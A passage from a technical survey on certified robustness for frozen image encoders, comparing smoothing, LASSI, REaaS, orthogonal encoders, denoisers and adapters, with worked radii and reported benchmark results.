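A vote doesn't always do better than averaging the embeddings. Suppose 45% of the noisy embeddings lie 0.9 inside the original class's side of the boundary and 55% lie 0.1 beyond it. The rival class wins the vote, but the averaged embedding is on the original class's side with a margin of 0.35, and the direct calculation certifies a radius of 0.45σ. The two methods produce different smoothed models, so an operator should compare their accuracy on clean images as well as their radii.

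### Why the cosine route needs such stable embeddings

A mean cosine of 0.99875 corresponds to a root-mean-square distance of 0.05 between the noisy embeddings and the clean one, which is exactly the margin. Similarly, for any small margin, the cosine route can certify a decision only if the embedding's total scatter is smaller than roughly the margin.

Total scatter includes movement parallel to the boundary, which cannot affect the decision. In the first constructed case, the spread of 0.03 covers only the direction perpendicular to the boundary. If the noise scatters the embedding by the same amount in two other directions, the total reaches 0.052 and the radius is zero. An embedding of several hundred numbers has many more directions. Scatter parallel to the boundary does not affect the vote or the direct calculation.

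Even so, the cosine route can certify a larger radius than the direct calculation, because the two use different information. The direct calculation depends on the averaged embedding's margin, while the cosine route depends on the clean embedding's margin and on how close the noisy embeddings stay to the clean one. For example, if the clean embedding has a margin of 0.866, it lies 60° from the boundary plane. If every noisy embedding points in one direction 10° nearer to the plane, the averaged embedding's margin is 0.766 and the direct calculation certifies a radius of 1.19σ. The mean cosine is 0.985, from which the cosine route certifies 1.75σ. Neither radius implies the other, and both are valid for a caption search on averaged embeddings. An operator can compute both from the same noisy copies, split the failure probability between them and report the larger.

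### What the weaker routes offer in return

With the averaging methods, the provider sends the client an averaged embedding, which takes about 3 kilobytes for 768 numbers, instead of the hundreds of megabytes of noisy embeddings needed for a vote. The client can compute a direct radius for any linear, prototype, nearest-neighbour or caption-search head from the averaged embedding alone. If the client later adds captions or retrains the classifier, it can recompute the radius with a little arithmetic, without running the encoder again.

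A single confidence statement also covers every such head. If the estimated average lies within e of the exact one, its measured distance to any plane is wrong by at most e. The client therefore needs no correction for the number of heads and can tune a head on the estimated embedding, whereas tuning a head on the same copies used for a vote would invalidate the vote. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, e is 0.015. A measured margin of 0.05 then counts as only 0.035, and the direct radius falls from 0.063σ to 0.044σ. If the live system also estimates the attacked image's average from 100,000 copies, allowing for that second error reduces the radius to 0.024σ.

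The cosine route needs only one extra number per image, the score S. Because its margin comes from the raw embedding, the owner can check any list of captions without remeasuring margins on averaged embeddings.

The distance bound is the most general of the three because it works for a boundary of any shape, as long as another method supplies the margin. The direct calculation requires a flat boundary, and the cosine threshold requires a head whose output doesn't depend on the embedding's length.

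## Certifying the head separately and joining the two guarantees

A classifier head with hidden layers has a curved decision boundary, and no simple formula gives the distance from an embedding to that boundary. The head's owner can still certify the head by treating the embedding as its input and applying a method designed for whole classifiers. The encoder's owner separately bounds how far the embedding can move. Neither party needs to see the other's model, but the two results must be compatible.

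### The joining rule

Let z be the embedding that the head receives for the clean image. Suppose no attack within the budget moves the embedding by more than d, and the head gives the same decision for every vector less than r away from z. If d < r, no attack within the budget can change the decision.

Either guarantee may rest on random sampling, which leaves some chance that it is wrong. If the encoder's bound is wrong with probability at most α_e and the head's with probability at most α_h, the probability that at least one is wrong is at most α_e + α_h. When T heads share one encoder bound, the probability that at least one of the bounds is wrong is at most α_e + T·α_h.

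Smoothing gives r for any head. The client adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to the embedding instead of the image, runs the voting algorithm on the head alone, and gets r = τΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the lower bound on the winning class's share. This takes 100,000 runs of the head but no further runs of the encoder. The live system must then also use the smoothed head.

For example, suppose a frozen encoder produces embeddings of length 1, which are averaged over image noise of σ = 0.25. With τ = 0.1, a head that returns the same class on 99,000 of 100,000 noisy embeddings has r = 0.229. By the distance bound for averaged embeddings, an attack shorter than 0.072 cannot move the embedding that far, so it cannot change the decision. Allowing a sampling error of 0.015 for each of the two averages reduces the safe radius to 0.063.

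In 768 dimensions, noise of 0.1 per coordinate has a length of about 2.8, nearly three times the length of the embedding. Most of this noise does not affect a linear head's output, but a deeper head will usually need training on noisy embeddings. This training takes little compute, because the client can add fresh noise to stored embeddings in every round.

### LASSI: a bound on changes to chosen attributes

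*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* applies the joining rule to fairness, aiming to prove that a classifier gives the same answer for people who differ only in, say, skin tone. In its method, LASSI, a regulator defines which images count as similar, a producer trains the encoder, and consumers train the heads.

Pixel distance is a poor measure of this kind of similarity, because a different skin tone changes many pixels at once. The regulator instead uses Glow, a generative model that turns an image into a vector of the same size, called its latent code, and can turn the code back into exactly the same image. Subtracting the mean code of photographs without pale skin from the mean code of those with it gives a direction a. If E(x) is the latent code of image x, the images similar to x are those with codes on a line segment:

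S(x) = {E(x) + t·a : −1 ≤ t ≤ 1}

The producer trains a network R that turns latent codes into embeddings of 512 numbers. For each training image, it draws ten random points on the segment and adjusts R to reduce the largest distance between their embeddings and the original's. This brings the embeddings of similar images closer together but doesn't guarantee a bound on their distance, so the producer then applies center smoothing, adding noise to the single number t. Noisy copies of a similar image lie on the same line as noisy copies of x but are centred at a different t, so the center-smoothing proof applies with t as the input.

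To certify an image:

1. Compute its latent code and apply center smoothing to R along the line. This gives a centre z and a bound d on how far the centre can move within the segment. Stop if center smoothing abstains.
2. Add noise to z and take a vote over the head's answers to obtain r.
3. Return "certified" if d < r, and "not certified" otherwise.

The theorem states that after a "certified" result, all images in the similarity set get the same decision with probability at least 1 − α_e − α_h. With the paper's settings of α_e = 0.01 and α_h = 0.001, that is 98.9%. However, as with center smoothing in general, α_e applies to each similar image separately.

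The main experiments use 312 test photographs of celebrities and average the results over five training runs. The task in the table is to detect smiling.

| Attributes that may vary | Ordinary training | Training with extra generated images | LASSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 0.6% certified | 12.2% | 98.0% |
| Youth | 38.2% | 43.0% | 98.8% |
| Pale skin, youth and blond hair together | 0.0% | 3.6% | 86.5% |

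Accuracy was about 86% in all nine cases, compared with 91% for a standard network trained directly on the photographs. The percentages in the table count every image with a provably constant decision, whether or not it is correct.

The rise from 0.6% to 98.0% exaggerates the change in the classifier's behaviour. When the researchers tested only the two ends of each segment, the decision stayed the same for 78.4% of images under ordinary training and 99.6% with LASSI. Most of the remaining gain comes from a much smaller bound d. Under ordinary training, d averaged 33.4 on validation images, which is more than the length of a typical embedding (about 22.6) and therefore more than its distance from any flat boundary through the origin. With LASSI, 97.1% of validation images passed even when the head's noise was 0.25. A vote with that much noise can certify at most 0.95, so d was below 0.95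 for every image that passed.

The heads in these experiments are linear, so the margin formula would have given r exactly, without noise or sampling. The experiments show that the joining rule works, but they provide little evidence about heads that need smoothing to certify r.

The certificates also failed occasionally, as the theorem allows. In 8 of 150 combinations of model, task and attribute, one certified image got a different decision at an end of its segment. That is one image in 312, or 0.3%, which is well within the permitted 1.1%.

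### What LASSI's threat model leaves out

The guarantee covers changes along the chosen attributes, not arbitrary changes to pixels. An attacker who alters a few pixels almost certainly moves the latent code off the line, and then the certificate does not apply, however small the alteration. Covering such attacks would require noise in every direction of pixel space, and keeping an encoder stable under that noise is much harder than keeping it stable along one line.

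Even for a named attribute, the result depends heavily on how the regulator computes the direction. With ordinary training and pale skin as the attribute, the certified share was 0.6% when the direction was the difference of means, 34.0% when it was perpendicular to the boundary of a linear pale-skin detector, and 89.0% when it came from a method designed to remove correlations with the target label. To fix the threat model, a regulator therefore needs to publish the direction, its length and the generative model as well as the name of the attribute.

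Glow may also be unable to represent some images that a person would call similar. The researchers tested this on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, which include true images of each object at 15 orientations. LASSI certified 81.3% of the images. The classifier's decision varied between true orientations for only 0.3%, and none of those images had a certificate. This check isn't possible with photographs of faces, because nobody has pictures of the same person with a different skin tone.

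### LASSI on seven unseen tasks

For the transfer test, the producer trained the encoder without task labels. A second network learned to reconstruct the latent code from the embedding, which encouraged the embedding to keep general information about the image. Consumers then trained linear heads for seven tasks: smiling, high cheekbones, open mouth, lipstick, heavy make-up, wavy hair and eyebrows.

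When one attribute could vary, between 87.5% and 96.0% of images received certificates, depending on the task and attribute. When all three could vary together, the range was 80.4% to 87.0%. One encoder can therefore support guarantees for heads that its producer never saw.

The loss of accuracy varied by task. With pale skin as the protected attribute, the open-mouth head was right on 81.5% of images, against 92.9% for a network trained directly on that task. The eyebrow head scored 78.3%, not far above the 71.8% from always giving the more common answer. All seven tasks used the same collection of celebrity photographs, so they tested new labels on a familiar kind of image.

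A similar test used a second face dataset, with race as the protected attribute and a head that sorted people into nine age groups. LASSI certified 72.0% of images, but its accuracy was 34.3%, compared with 42.2% for ordinary training on the task.

### REaaS: converting the client's radius

LASSI's producer bounds how far the embedding can move under a fixed set of changes. Qu and colleagues instead start from the head's radius and work back to the image. In their REaaS system, the provider offers two interfaces. Feature-API takes an image and returns its embedding. F2IPerturb-API takes an image and an embedding-space radius r, and returns a pixel-space radius ρ such that no perturbation shorter than ρ moves the embedding by r or more.

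A client requests the embedding of a test image, certifies its own head around that embedding by any method, and sends r to the provider for conversion. The provider learns only r about the head and reveals nothing about the encoder's layers to the client. Unlike LASSI's head, the client's head receives the plain embedding from a single encoder pass.

The provider would ideally return the largest possible ρ, but finding it is too hard for a deep network. Instead, the provider searches for a value that is certainly safe:

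1. Start with a range for ρ from 0 to 10 and test its midpoint.
2. Use CROWN, a method that works through a network layer by layer, to enclose each coordinate of the embedding between two linear functions of the image. Their extreme values over all perturbations of length ρ limit how far coordinate i can fall or rise. Call the larger of these two limits Mᵢ.
3. Combine the limits into a bound on the movement of the whole embedding, √(M₁² + M₂² + … + M_k²).
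4. If this bound is below r, continue in the upper half of the range. Otherwise, continue in the lower half.
5. Stop when the range is narrower than 0.001, and return its lower end.

The conversion involves no random sampling, so α_e = 0. If the client also uses CROWN on its head, the whole certificate is deterministic. If the client smooths the head instead, the certificate can fail only through sampling error in the vote.

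Step 3 can overestimate how far the embedding moves because it assumes that every coordinate reaches its limit under the same perturbation. Suppose a linear encoder has 256 outputs, as in these experiments, and the outputs measure the image along orthogonal directions. An attack of length ρ moves the embedding by at most ρ, but it could move any single coordinate by ρ, so the formula gives √256 · ρ = 16ρ and the provider would return a radius 16 times too small.

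To include resizing in the conversion, the provider can treat it as an extra first layer of the encoder, because shrinking an image by standard interpolation is a linear operation. The returned radius then applies to the client's original image.

### Pre-training and results for REaaS

The conversion gives useful radii only if the encoder does not stretch small changes too much. To limit this stretching, Qu and colleagues add a penalty during pre-training. They estimate each linear layer's *spectral norm*, the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen a vector. They multiply these norms to get an upper bound on the encoder's Lipschitz constant, and add a small multiple of that bound to the training loss. A heavier penalty makes the embedding more stable but reduces accuracy on clean images.

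The next table gives average certified radii for the image datasets CIFAR-10, SVHN (house-number digits) and STL-10 (photographs). The encoders were pre-trained on Tiny-ImageNet. Their ordinary pre-training method, MoCo, teaches an encoder to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same image. All the heads have two hidden layers.

| Encoder and certificate | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
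|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder, vote over the whole pipeline | 0.157 | 0.226 | 0.134 |
| Ordinary encoder, smoothed head and REaaS conversion | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| Spectral-norm encoder, smoothed head and REaaS conversion | 0.171 | 0.275 | 0.143 |
| Client has the encoder and may retrain it, vote over the whole pipeline | 0.188 | 0.302 | 0.151 |

With the same ordinary encoder, the whole-pipeline vote certifies an average radius 8 to 20 times larger than REaaS does. Qu and colleagues conclude that REaaS gives larger radii than end-to-end smoothing, but they compare the first and third rows, which use different encoders. Someone with a frozen encoder that was not trained for stability should expect a result like the second row.

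Training the encoder against attacks instead of penalising its layers hardly helps. RoCL, which does this without labels, reached only 0.024 on CIFAR-10. An encoder that resists known attacks may still stretch distances enough to make CROWN's bounds useless.

The clear advantage of REaaS is that it puts less load on the service. Smoothing the whole pipeline took 25 queries for each training image and 100,000 for each test image, while REaaS needs one for each training image and two for each test image. The server's time per test image fell from about 74 seconds to one second.

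These savings come from a small encoder with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, for images of 32 by 32 pixels. CROWN's running time grows with the square of the number of layers and the cube of the widest layer's size, so making the widest layer ten times larger multiplies the time by about a thousand. The bounds also tend to loosen with depth. The results therefore do not show that a provider could offer the conversion for an encoder the size of CLIP's.

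### Orthogonal encoders: adding noise after the encoder

A radius certified around the encoder's output applies unchanged to its input if the encoder never increases distances. Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, split a network in two, build the first part, f, with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and add noise to its output. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the second part most often assigns to f(x) + noise. If the decision is certified within a radius r of f(x) and f has Lipschitz constant L, an attack on x shorter than r/L moves f(x) by less than r, so it cannot change the decision. *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) also divides the radius by L, in a method for classifying images from new domains. The printed theorem in Zeng, Su and Huang's paper defines L as the Lipschitz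 constant of the second part, but the proof correctly uses that of the first.

To get a constant of 1, Zeng and colleagues use orthogonal convolutions, linear layers that preserve the length of every vector. They separate these layers with GroupSort, which divides numbers into groups and sorts each group. Shortcut connections, which add a layer's input to its output, could double a distance, so they replace the sum with a weighted average.

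They describe the resulting encoder as preserving all distances, but it can shrink some of them. For instance, GroupSort turns both (1, 2) and (2, 1) into (1, 2). The guarantee still holds because it needs only an upper limit on distances, but the shrinking makes the certified radius smaller than necessary.

The noise enters after the first part, so that part runs once per image and only the rest runs 100,000 times. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25.

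| Share of shortcut blocks made orthogonal | Seconds to certify one image | Average certified radius | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (noise on the image) | 11.2 | 0.472 | 80.8% |
| 5 of 18 | 10.4 | 0.475 | 79.7% |
| 9 of 18 | 7.9 | 0.444 | 77.6% |
| 13 of 18 | 6.1 | 0.387 | 71.3% |

Moving the noise deeper saves more time but requires more orthogonal layers. Orthogonal layers limit what the network can express and are hard to train, partly because the usual stabilising layers, such as batch normalisation, would break the orthogonality constraint. Without noise, accuracy fell from 93.2% for the ordinary network to 79.4% with 13 of 18 blocks orthogonal.

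On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the method cut certification time from 100 seconds to 48, while the average radius fell from 0.654 to 0.532 and accuracy from 73.9% to 69.7%. Those radii are hard to reconcile with other work. At σ = 1.0, the baseline, which adds noise to the image, has an average radius of 2.12, whereas Cohen and colleagues certified only 19% of images at a radius of 2.0. Adding the noise after rescaling the pixel values could explain the discrepancy. Zeng's two systems are safer to compare with each other than with published radii.

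### Why an ordinary pretrained encoder does not qualify

Adding noise after an ordinary encoder is easy, and the vote still gives a valid radius r in embedding space. But converting r to a pixel radius requires a proven Lipschitz bound L for the encoder. If the only available bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, and that product is in the millions, an embedding radius of 0.3 becomes a pixel radius of less than a millionth. Dividing all the embeddings by L reduces the bound to 1, but it also brings the classes L times closer together, so r shrinks by the same factor and the pixel radius stays the same.

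Most large encoders are transformers, whose attention layers combine image patches using weights that depend on the image. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) note in *LipNeXt* that there is no straightforward way to control the Lipschitz constant of these layers.

In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) estimate L instead of proving it. They use a robust version of CLIP's encoder, which they fine-tune further. Their head models each class as a Gaussian distribution of embeddings and has an explicit certified radius. To carry the radius back to the image, they use CLEVER, which estimates the encoder's local Lipschitz constant from its slopes at sampled points. Sampling can miss the steepest point, so the estimate may be too low and the resulting radius too large.

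Emmanouilidis and colleagues report 78.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, but that figure is only as reliable as the estimates used to compute it. Their printed formula also wrongly multiplies only one of the two terms in the denominator by L. If the code does the same, the radius can be nearly twice as large as it should be when L is large.

Building the Lipschitz constraint into the network from the start avoids having to estimate the constant. This approach has improved since 2021. LipNeXt, which has up to two billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 1 throughout, replaces attention and convolutions with shifts of the image's features between neighbouring positions. On ImageNet, it certifies 22.4% of images at a radius of 1.0, eight percentage points more than the previous best model of this type, and its ordinary accuracy is 41.0%. Majority voting with a denoiser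 and an unmodified classifier certifies more than twice as many images, but LipNeXt needs only one pass per image and its certificates have no failure probability.

The main obstacles are now accuracy and the lack of a general-purpose encoder of this kind, rather than speed. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library of such layers, reports that they run only about 10% slower than unconstrained convolutions. Hu and colleagues leave training on image–caption pairs, the kind of data behind CLIP, to future work.

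### Who computes, who trusts whom, and where slack builds up

| | LASSI | REaaS | Orthogonal encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bounds the embedding's movement | Provider, for each image, by sampling | Provider, for each image and each radius sent, layer by layer | Whoever builds the encoder, once, by design |
| Who certifies the head | Client, by vote | Client, by any method | Client, by vote |
| Changes covered | Chosen attributes | All pixel changes up to a Euclidean length | All pixel changes up to a Euclidean length |
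| What can fail by chance | Both bounds | The head's bound, if the client smooths it | The head's bound |
| What the head receives in live use | Center-smoothed embedding | Plain embedding | Plain embedding with noise added |

The client must trust the provider in all three cases. A REaaS client cannot check that a returned radius is valid, because the proof depends on weights it never sees. It can only try to refute the radius by searching for a shorter perturbation that moves the embedding by r or more. It must also trust that the provider has not updated the encoder between the two requests, and it must send its raw images, which may be private. With an orthogonal encoder, anyone who has the weights can verify the constant, but a client with only remote access must trust the value the provider states.

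The provider also takes a risk, because the radii reveal something about the encoder. Qu and colleagues tested whether the radii help an attacker train a copy of it. Classifiers built on the copy were 62.3% accurate when the attacker used only embeddings, and 59.4% to 63.4% accurate when the attacker also used radii. The radii therefore made little difference in that test.

A provider could reduce the number of requests by publishing, for each image, the farthest the embedding can move at several attack lengths. The client would then look up the longest attack that moves the embedding by less than r, and could repeat this for each new head without revealing anything about the head.

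The combined guarantee is conservative for three reasons. The bound d on the embedding's movement is usually too large, because center smoothing triples a distance and the REaaS conversion adds up worst cases that may not occur together. The head's radius r is usually too small, because it is also a worst-case bound. Finally, the joining rule assumes that the embedding makes its largest possible move straight towards the nearest part of the head's boundary. If that move is in another direction, the rule can reject a safe decision even when d and r are both exact.

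The REaaS experiments give some idea of the third loss. When Qu and colleagues ran CROWN through the encoder and head together, the average radius on CIFAR-10 was 0.157, against 0.138 when they certified the parts separately and joined the results. The loss was 10% to 12% across the three datasets. In these tests, splitting the certificate reduced the radius much less than using an encoder that had not been trained for stability did.

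## Making a frozen encoder stable under noise

Every certificate obtained by adding noise to the image depends on how the encoder responds to noisy images, and encoders trained on clean photographs usually respond badly. At σ = 0.25, the noise added to a 224 by 224 colour image has a length of about 97, nearly 200 times as long as an attack of length 0.5. If that much noise scrambles the embedding, no method gives a useful radius. The votes split, the Gaussian robustness score falls, and center smoothing needs a very large ball. The distance bound doesn't change, but the margins between averaged embeddings shrink.

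Every formula for the radius has σ as a factor, but a larger σ also makes the embedding less stable. More noise therefore helps only if something else keeps the embedding stable. Xia and colleagues measured both effects on the image encoders of CLIP, Google's SigLIP 2 and a CLIP variant called EVA-CLIP. When they doubled σ from 0.25 to 0.5, the mean radius for a cosine of 0.5 fell from 0.118 to 0.101 for CLIP and from 0.068 to 0.009 for EVA-CLIP. For SigLIP 2 it rose only from 0.130 to 0.134.

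### A denoiser trained for the classifier

The least intrusive remedy is to pass the noisy image through a denoiser D, a network that removes noise, before it reaches the frozen model. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained such denoisers for existing classifiers. At a radius of 0.5, a frozen ResNet-50 certified 4% of ImageNet images without a denoiser and 33% with one, compared with 52% for a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images.

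The denoiser D, which cleans each noisy image before the frozen classifier sees it, was trained with one of two losses. The reconstruction loss, standard for denoisers, is the mean of ‖D(x + ε) − x‖², where x is the clean image and ε is the added noise. The stability loss compares the classifier's output on the denoised image with its label for the clean image, and trains D to make the two agree. The classifier's weights stay fixed, but gradients pass back through them to the denoiser. Denoisers trained with the stability loss left strange artefacts in the images, yet more images could be certified. For certification, preserving the features the classifier uses matters more than producing images that look clean.

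The stability loss requires the classifier's weights, which customers of an online service do not have. Salman and colleagues therefore trained denoisers using other, public classifiers. These denoisers worked almost as well, with 31% of images certified. They also put denoisers in front of commercial services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. To save money, they used only 100 noisy copies per image, which limits the radius to 0.37 at α = 0.001.

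### Why the proof survives, and what it covers

The smoothing theorems hold for any function of the noisy image, including a denoiser followed by an encoder, so the denoiser needs no guarantee of its own. If it turns a dog into a cat on some noisy copies, the radius shrinks, but the certificate remains valid. The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the operator added, not the attacker's perturbation.

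The system must add noise to the received image before denoising it. If it denoised first, the radius would apply to the denoised image. Converting it to a radius around the received image would require a Lipschitz bound for the denoiser, which is as hard to get as one for the encoder.

The certificate covers the smoothed version of the new pipeline, including the denoiser. Salman and colleagues say that it does not cover the old classifier.

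### An off-the-shelf diffusion model as the denoiser

Salman and colleagues needed a separate denoiser for each noise level. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided training one at all by using a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise of many different strengths. During training, such a model sees images of the form

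x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε, where ε ~ N(0, I)

and the constant α_t falls as the timestep t increases. Smoothing uses x + σε instead, without shrinking the image. Multiplying that by √α_t gives exactly the form above if

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t

To classify one noisy copy, the operator finds the timestep that satisfies this equation, multiplies the noisy image by √α_t, runs the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image, and passes the estimate to the frozen classifier. Diffusion models usually expect pixel values from −1 to 1 rather than 0 to 1, which doubles every distance. A noise level of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale therefore becomes 1.0, so α_t is 1/2, and the operator must halve any radius computed on the wider scale to convert it back.

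Carlini and colleagues denoise each image in a single diffusion step, whereas generating one from scratch takes hundreds. Each further step adds fresh noise and made-up detail, so the result looks sharper but may show something else. Replacing the single step with a sampler that adds no fresh noise raised one classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 from 50.8% to 54.0%, and another's from 35.8% to 53.8%. However, this sampler needs 35 passes through the diffusion model for every noisy copy, which adds a lot of computation because certification already takes 10,000 copies.

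Training a denoiser on many noise levels helped at each of them. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a frozen classifier correctly classified 60.1% of images cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that level, and 72.3% of images cleaned by one with ordinary diffusion training, which covers many levels.

The ImageNet results show the trade-off in σ. The table gives certified accuracy with 10,000 copies per image.

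| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros appear because the radius cannot exceed 3.20σ at this number of copies. Certifying anything at a radius of 2.0 requires the highest noise level in the table, where accuracy without any attack is 23 points lower than at σ = 0.25.

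The rise from 33% in 2020 to 71% is due to both the denoiser and the classifier, which changed from a ResNet-50 to a transformer with 305 million parameters. When Carlini and colleagues kept the same diffusion model on CIFAR-10 but used a better classifier, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 55.7% to 63.0%. The method is still used to build base classifiers, as in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*.

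### Denoised images differ from natural ones

A frozen encoder behind a denoiser still receives images unlike those it was trained on. Hedayatnia and colleagues trace the difference to the denoiser's error in estimating the noise. If the true noise is ε and the model's estimate is ε̂, substituting into the equations above gives

denoised image = x + σ(ε − ε̂)

The denoiser's error is multiplied by σ, so it matters most at the noise levels needed for large certified radii. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, denoised copies were further from their originals at higher σ, both in Euclidean distance and in a measure of visual similarity. Even a perfect single-step denoiser would not fully recover the original, because its best estimate is the mean of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, which is blurred.

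At high noise levels, the denoised image may show the wrong object. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, call these images hallucinated and point out that training a classifier to give them the original image's label teaches it errors. Their method discards every denoised copy that the classifier no longer assigns to the right class and trains on the rest. If none remain, it keeps the copy closest to the right class. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 2.0 rose from 29.5% to 39.4%. Hedayatnia and colleagues do nearly the opposite. They adjust the noise to produce the denoised image that most misleads the classifier, and train on that. Each method beat training on random denoised images in its own tests, so it is not clear which principle is right.

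Neither method leaves the encoder frozen. Jang and colleagues update only about 1% of the parameters by using LoRA, which adds small trained matrices to fixed weights. This still changes the embeddings, so anyone with a head built on the old ones has to test it again. The training also uses class labels, which a provider doesn't have for tasks that don't exist yet.

### The Gaussian Smoothness Booster

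Xia and colleagues designed their *Gaussian Smoothness Booster* to stabilise an encoder without labels and without changing its weights. It has a denoiser P in front of the encoder f and a correction network M, the mapper, behind it:

boosted embedding = f(P(x + ε)) + M(f(P(x + ε)), σ)

The denoiser has about 10 million parameters, compared with 552 million for the diffusion model that Carlini and colleagues used on ImageNet. The mapper has three small blocks and takes σ as an input so it can make larger corrections at higher noise levels.

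Training has two stages, with eight noisy copies of each image:

1. Train the denoiser. One loss is 1 minus the mean cosine between f(P(x + ε)) and the clean embedding f(x), which directly rewards a higher Gaussian robustness score. The other is the reconstruction error of the image.
2. Fix the denoiser and train the mapper. The main loss is again 1 minus the mean cosine with the clean embedding, now measured after the correction. A statistical loss keeps the mean and spread of each embedding coordinate close to their clean values, so that existing heads still receive familiar inputs. An identity loss pushes the correction towards zero when σ is 0.

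The cosine loss serves the same purpose as Salman's stability loss but uses the clean embedding in place of the clean label, so it is not tailored to any particular head.

The cosine bound for averaged embeddings still applies to boosted embeddings because it holds for any fixed reference vector. Xia and colleagues use the *original* encoder's clean embedding as the reference and compare the boosted noisy embeddings with it. This guarantees that the boosted, averaged embedding of an attacked image stays close to the vector that existing heads would have received for the clean image. Implementations should rescale each boosted embedding to length 1 before averaging, because the proof requires unit length and adding a correction changes the length. The printed formula omits this step.

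In the evaluation, they trained a booster for each encoder on 5,000 ImageNet images from 50 classes. They computed radii for 2,500 validation images from the same classes, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table gives the mean radius for a cosine of 0.5 and the share of images with a radius of at least 0.25.

| Encoder and noise level | Mean radius, no booster | Mean radius, booster | Share at 0.25, no booster | Share at 0.25, booster |
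|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, σ = 0.25 | 0.118 | 0.267 | 0.1% | 63.0% |
| SigLIP 2, σ = 0.25 | 0.130 | 0.304 | 2.0% | 81.6% |
| EVA-CLIP, σ = 0.25 | 0.068 | 0.248 | 0.0% | 53.4% |
| CLIP, σ = 0.5 | 0.101 | 0.455 | 2.6% | 94.3% |
| SigLIP 2, σ = 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.514 | 5.6% | 98.1% |
| EVA-CLIP, σ = 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.363 | 0.1% | 74.0% |

With the booster, doubling the noise increases the mean radius for all three encoders. At σ = 0.5, the booster raises the share of images with a radius of at least 0.5 from 0% to 37.2% for CLIP, 56.4% for SigLIP 2 and 22.0% for EVA-CLIP.

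The gains are large, but the requirement is loose. For CLIP at σ = 0.5, an image with the mean radius of 0.455 has a score of about 0.94, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.89. A head that requires a cosine of 0.9 would get no certificate for that image, even against an attack of length zero. The evaluation also favours the booster, because its training data included the same 50 kinds of object.

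Attacks suggest that the embeddings are more robust than the certificates show. Xia and colleagues attacked the boosted encoders at σ = 0.5 with full access to all the components, trying to push the cosine below 0.5. With perturbations of length 1, the stronger of their two attacks failed on every image for CLIP and SigLIP 2. At length 4, it succeeded on 42% of images for CLIP and 54% for SigLIP 2. EVA-CLIP was much less robust, and the attack succeeded on 43% of its images at length 1.

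To separate the effects of the two components, Xia and colleagues certified CLIP at σ = 0.5 with each of them removed:

| Components | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45.3% | 37.0% | 25.3% | 6.6% |
| Mapper only | 52.1% | 42.9% | 34.2% | 29.8% |
| Denoiser only | 70.1% | 61.5% | 52.1% | 46.7% |
| Both | 79.0% | 72.6% | 63.6% | 50.0% |

The denoiser accounts for most of the improvement. The mean decision radius rises from 0.34 with neither component to 0.73 with the denoiser and 0.82 with both. This is plausible, since a mapper cannot restore information that the encoder has already lost. The paper describes the figures in the table as feature-level results, but the last row is identical to the paper's certified accuracies for ImageNet classification, so the figures must be decision certificates. That also explains why they are so much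 higher than the feature-level shares.

There is no comparison of the booster with a diffusion model in front of the same encoder, so an operator who can run this larger denoiser has no evidence that the booster is better.

### Adapters and prompts

An adapter is a small trainable network attached to a frozen one. *Certifying Adapters* (Deng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives the noisy image to both the frozen encoder and an adapter, adds the two output vectors, and passes the sum to a linear classifier. For transformers, the adapter consists of low-rank additions to the encoder's weight matrices and increases the number of parameters by about 0.1%. Because the method doesn't use a denoiser, each noisy copy takes little more computation than an ordinary pass through the encoder.

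The adapter and the classifier learn together from labelled noisy images, so the corrected embedding suits only one task. It also suits only the noise level used in training. An ImageNet adapter trained at σ = 0.5 gave 65% accuracy at that level and 0.2% at σ = 1.0. Combining three adapters, each trained at a different level, gave accuracies of 73%, 63% and 42% at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

Some of the paper's CIFAR-10 results look too good. With a transformer, Deng and colleagues report 92.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0, while the other methods in their comparison reach 32% to 38%. This may be because they added the noise after enlarging the 32 by 32 images to the transformer's input size. If that size was 224 by 224, a radius of 1.0 would correspond to only about 0.14 on the original image. Their ImageNet results are in line with other work and are safer to use.

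Shamshad, Hussein and Nandakumar (2025) take a similar approach to medical image models in *Parameter-Efficient Multimodal Adaptation for Certified Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*. They keep the model frozen and use a few examples to learn prompts, which are extra input vectors, for both the image and the text side. An earlier version that tuned only the text prompts did poorly at high noise levels, which makes sense because the damage happens on the image side. When there are no labelled examples, they tune small LoRA matrices on noisy copies of the test image, rewarding confident predictions.

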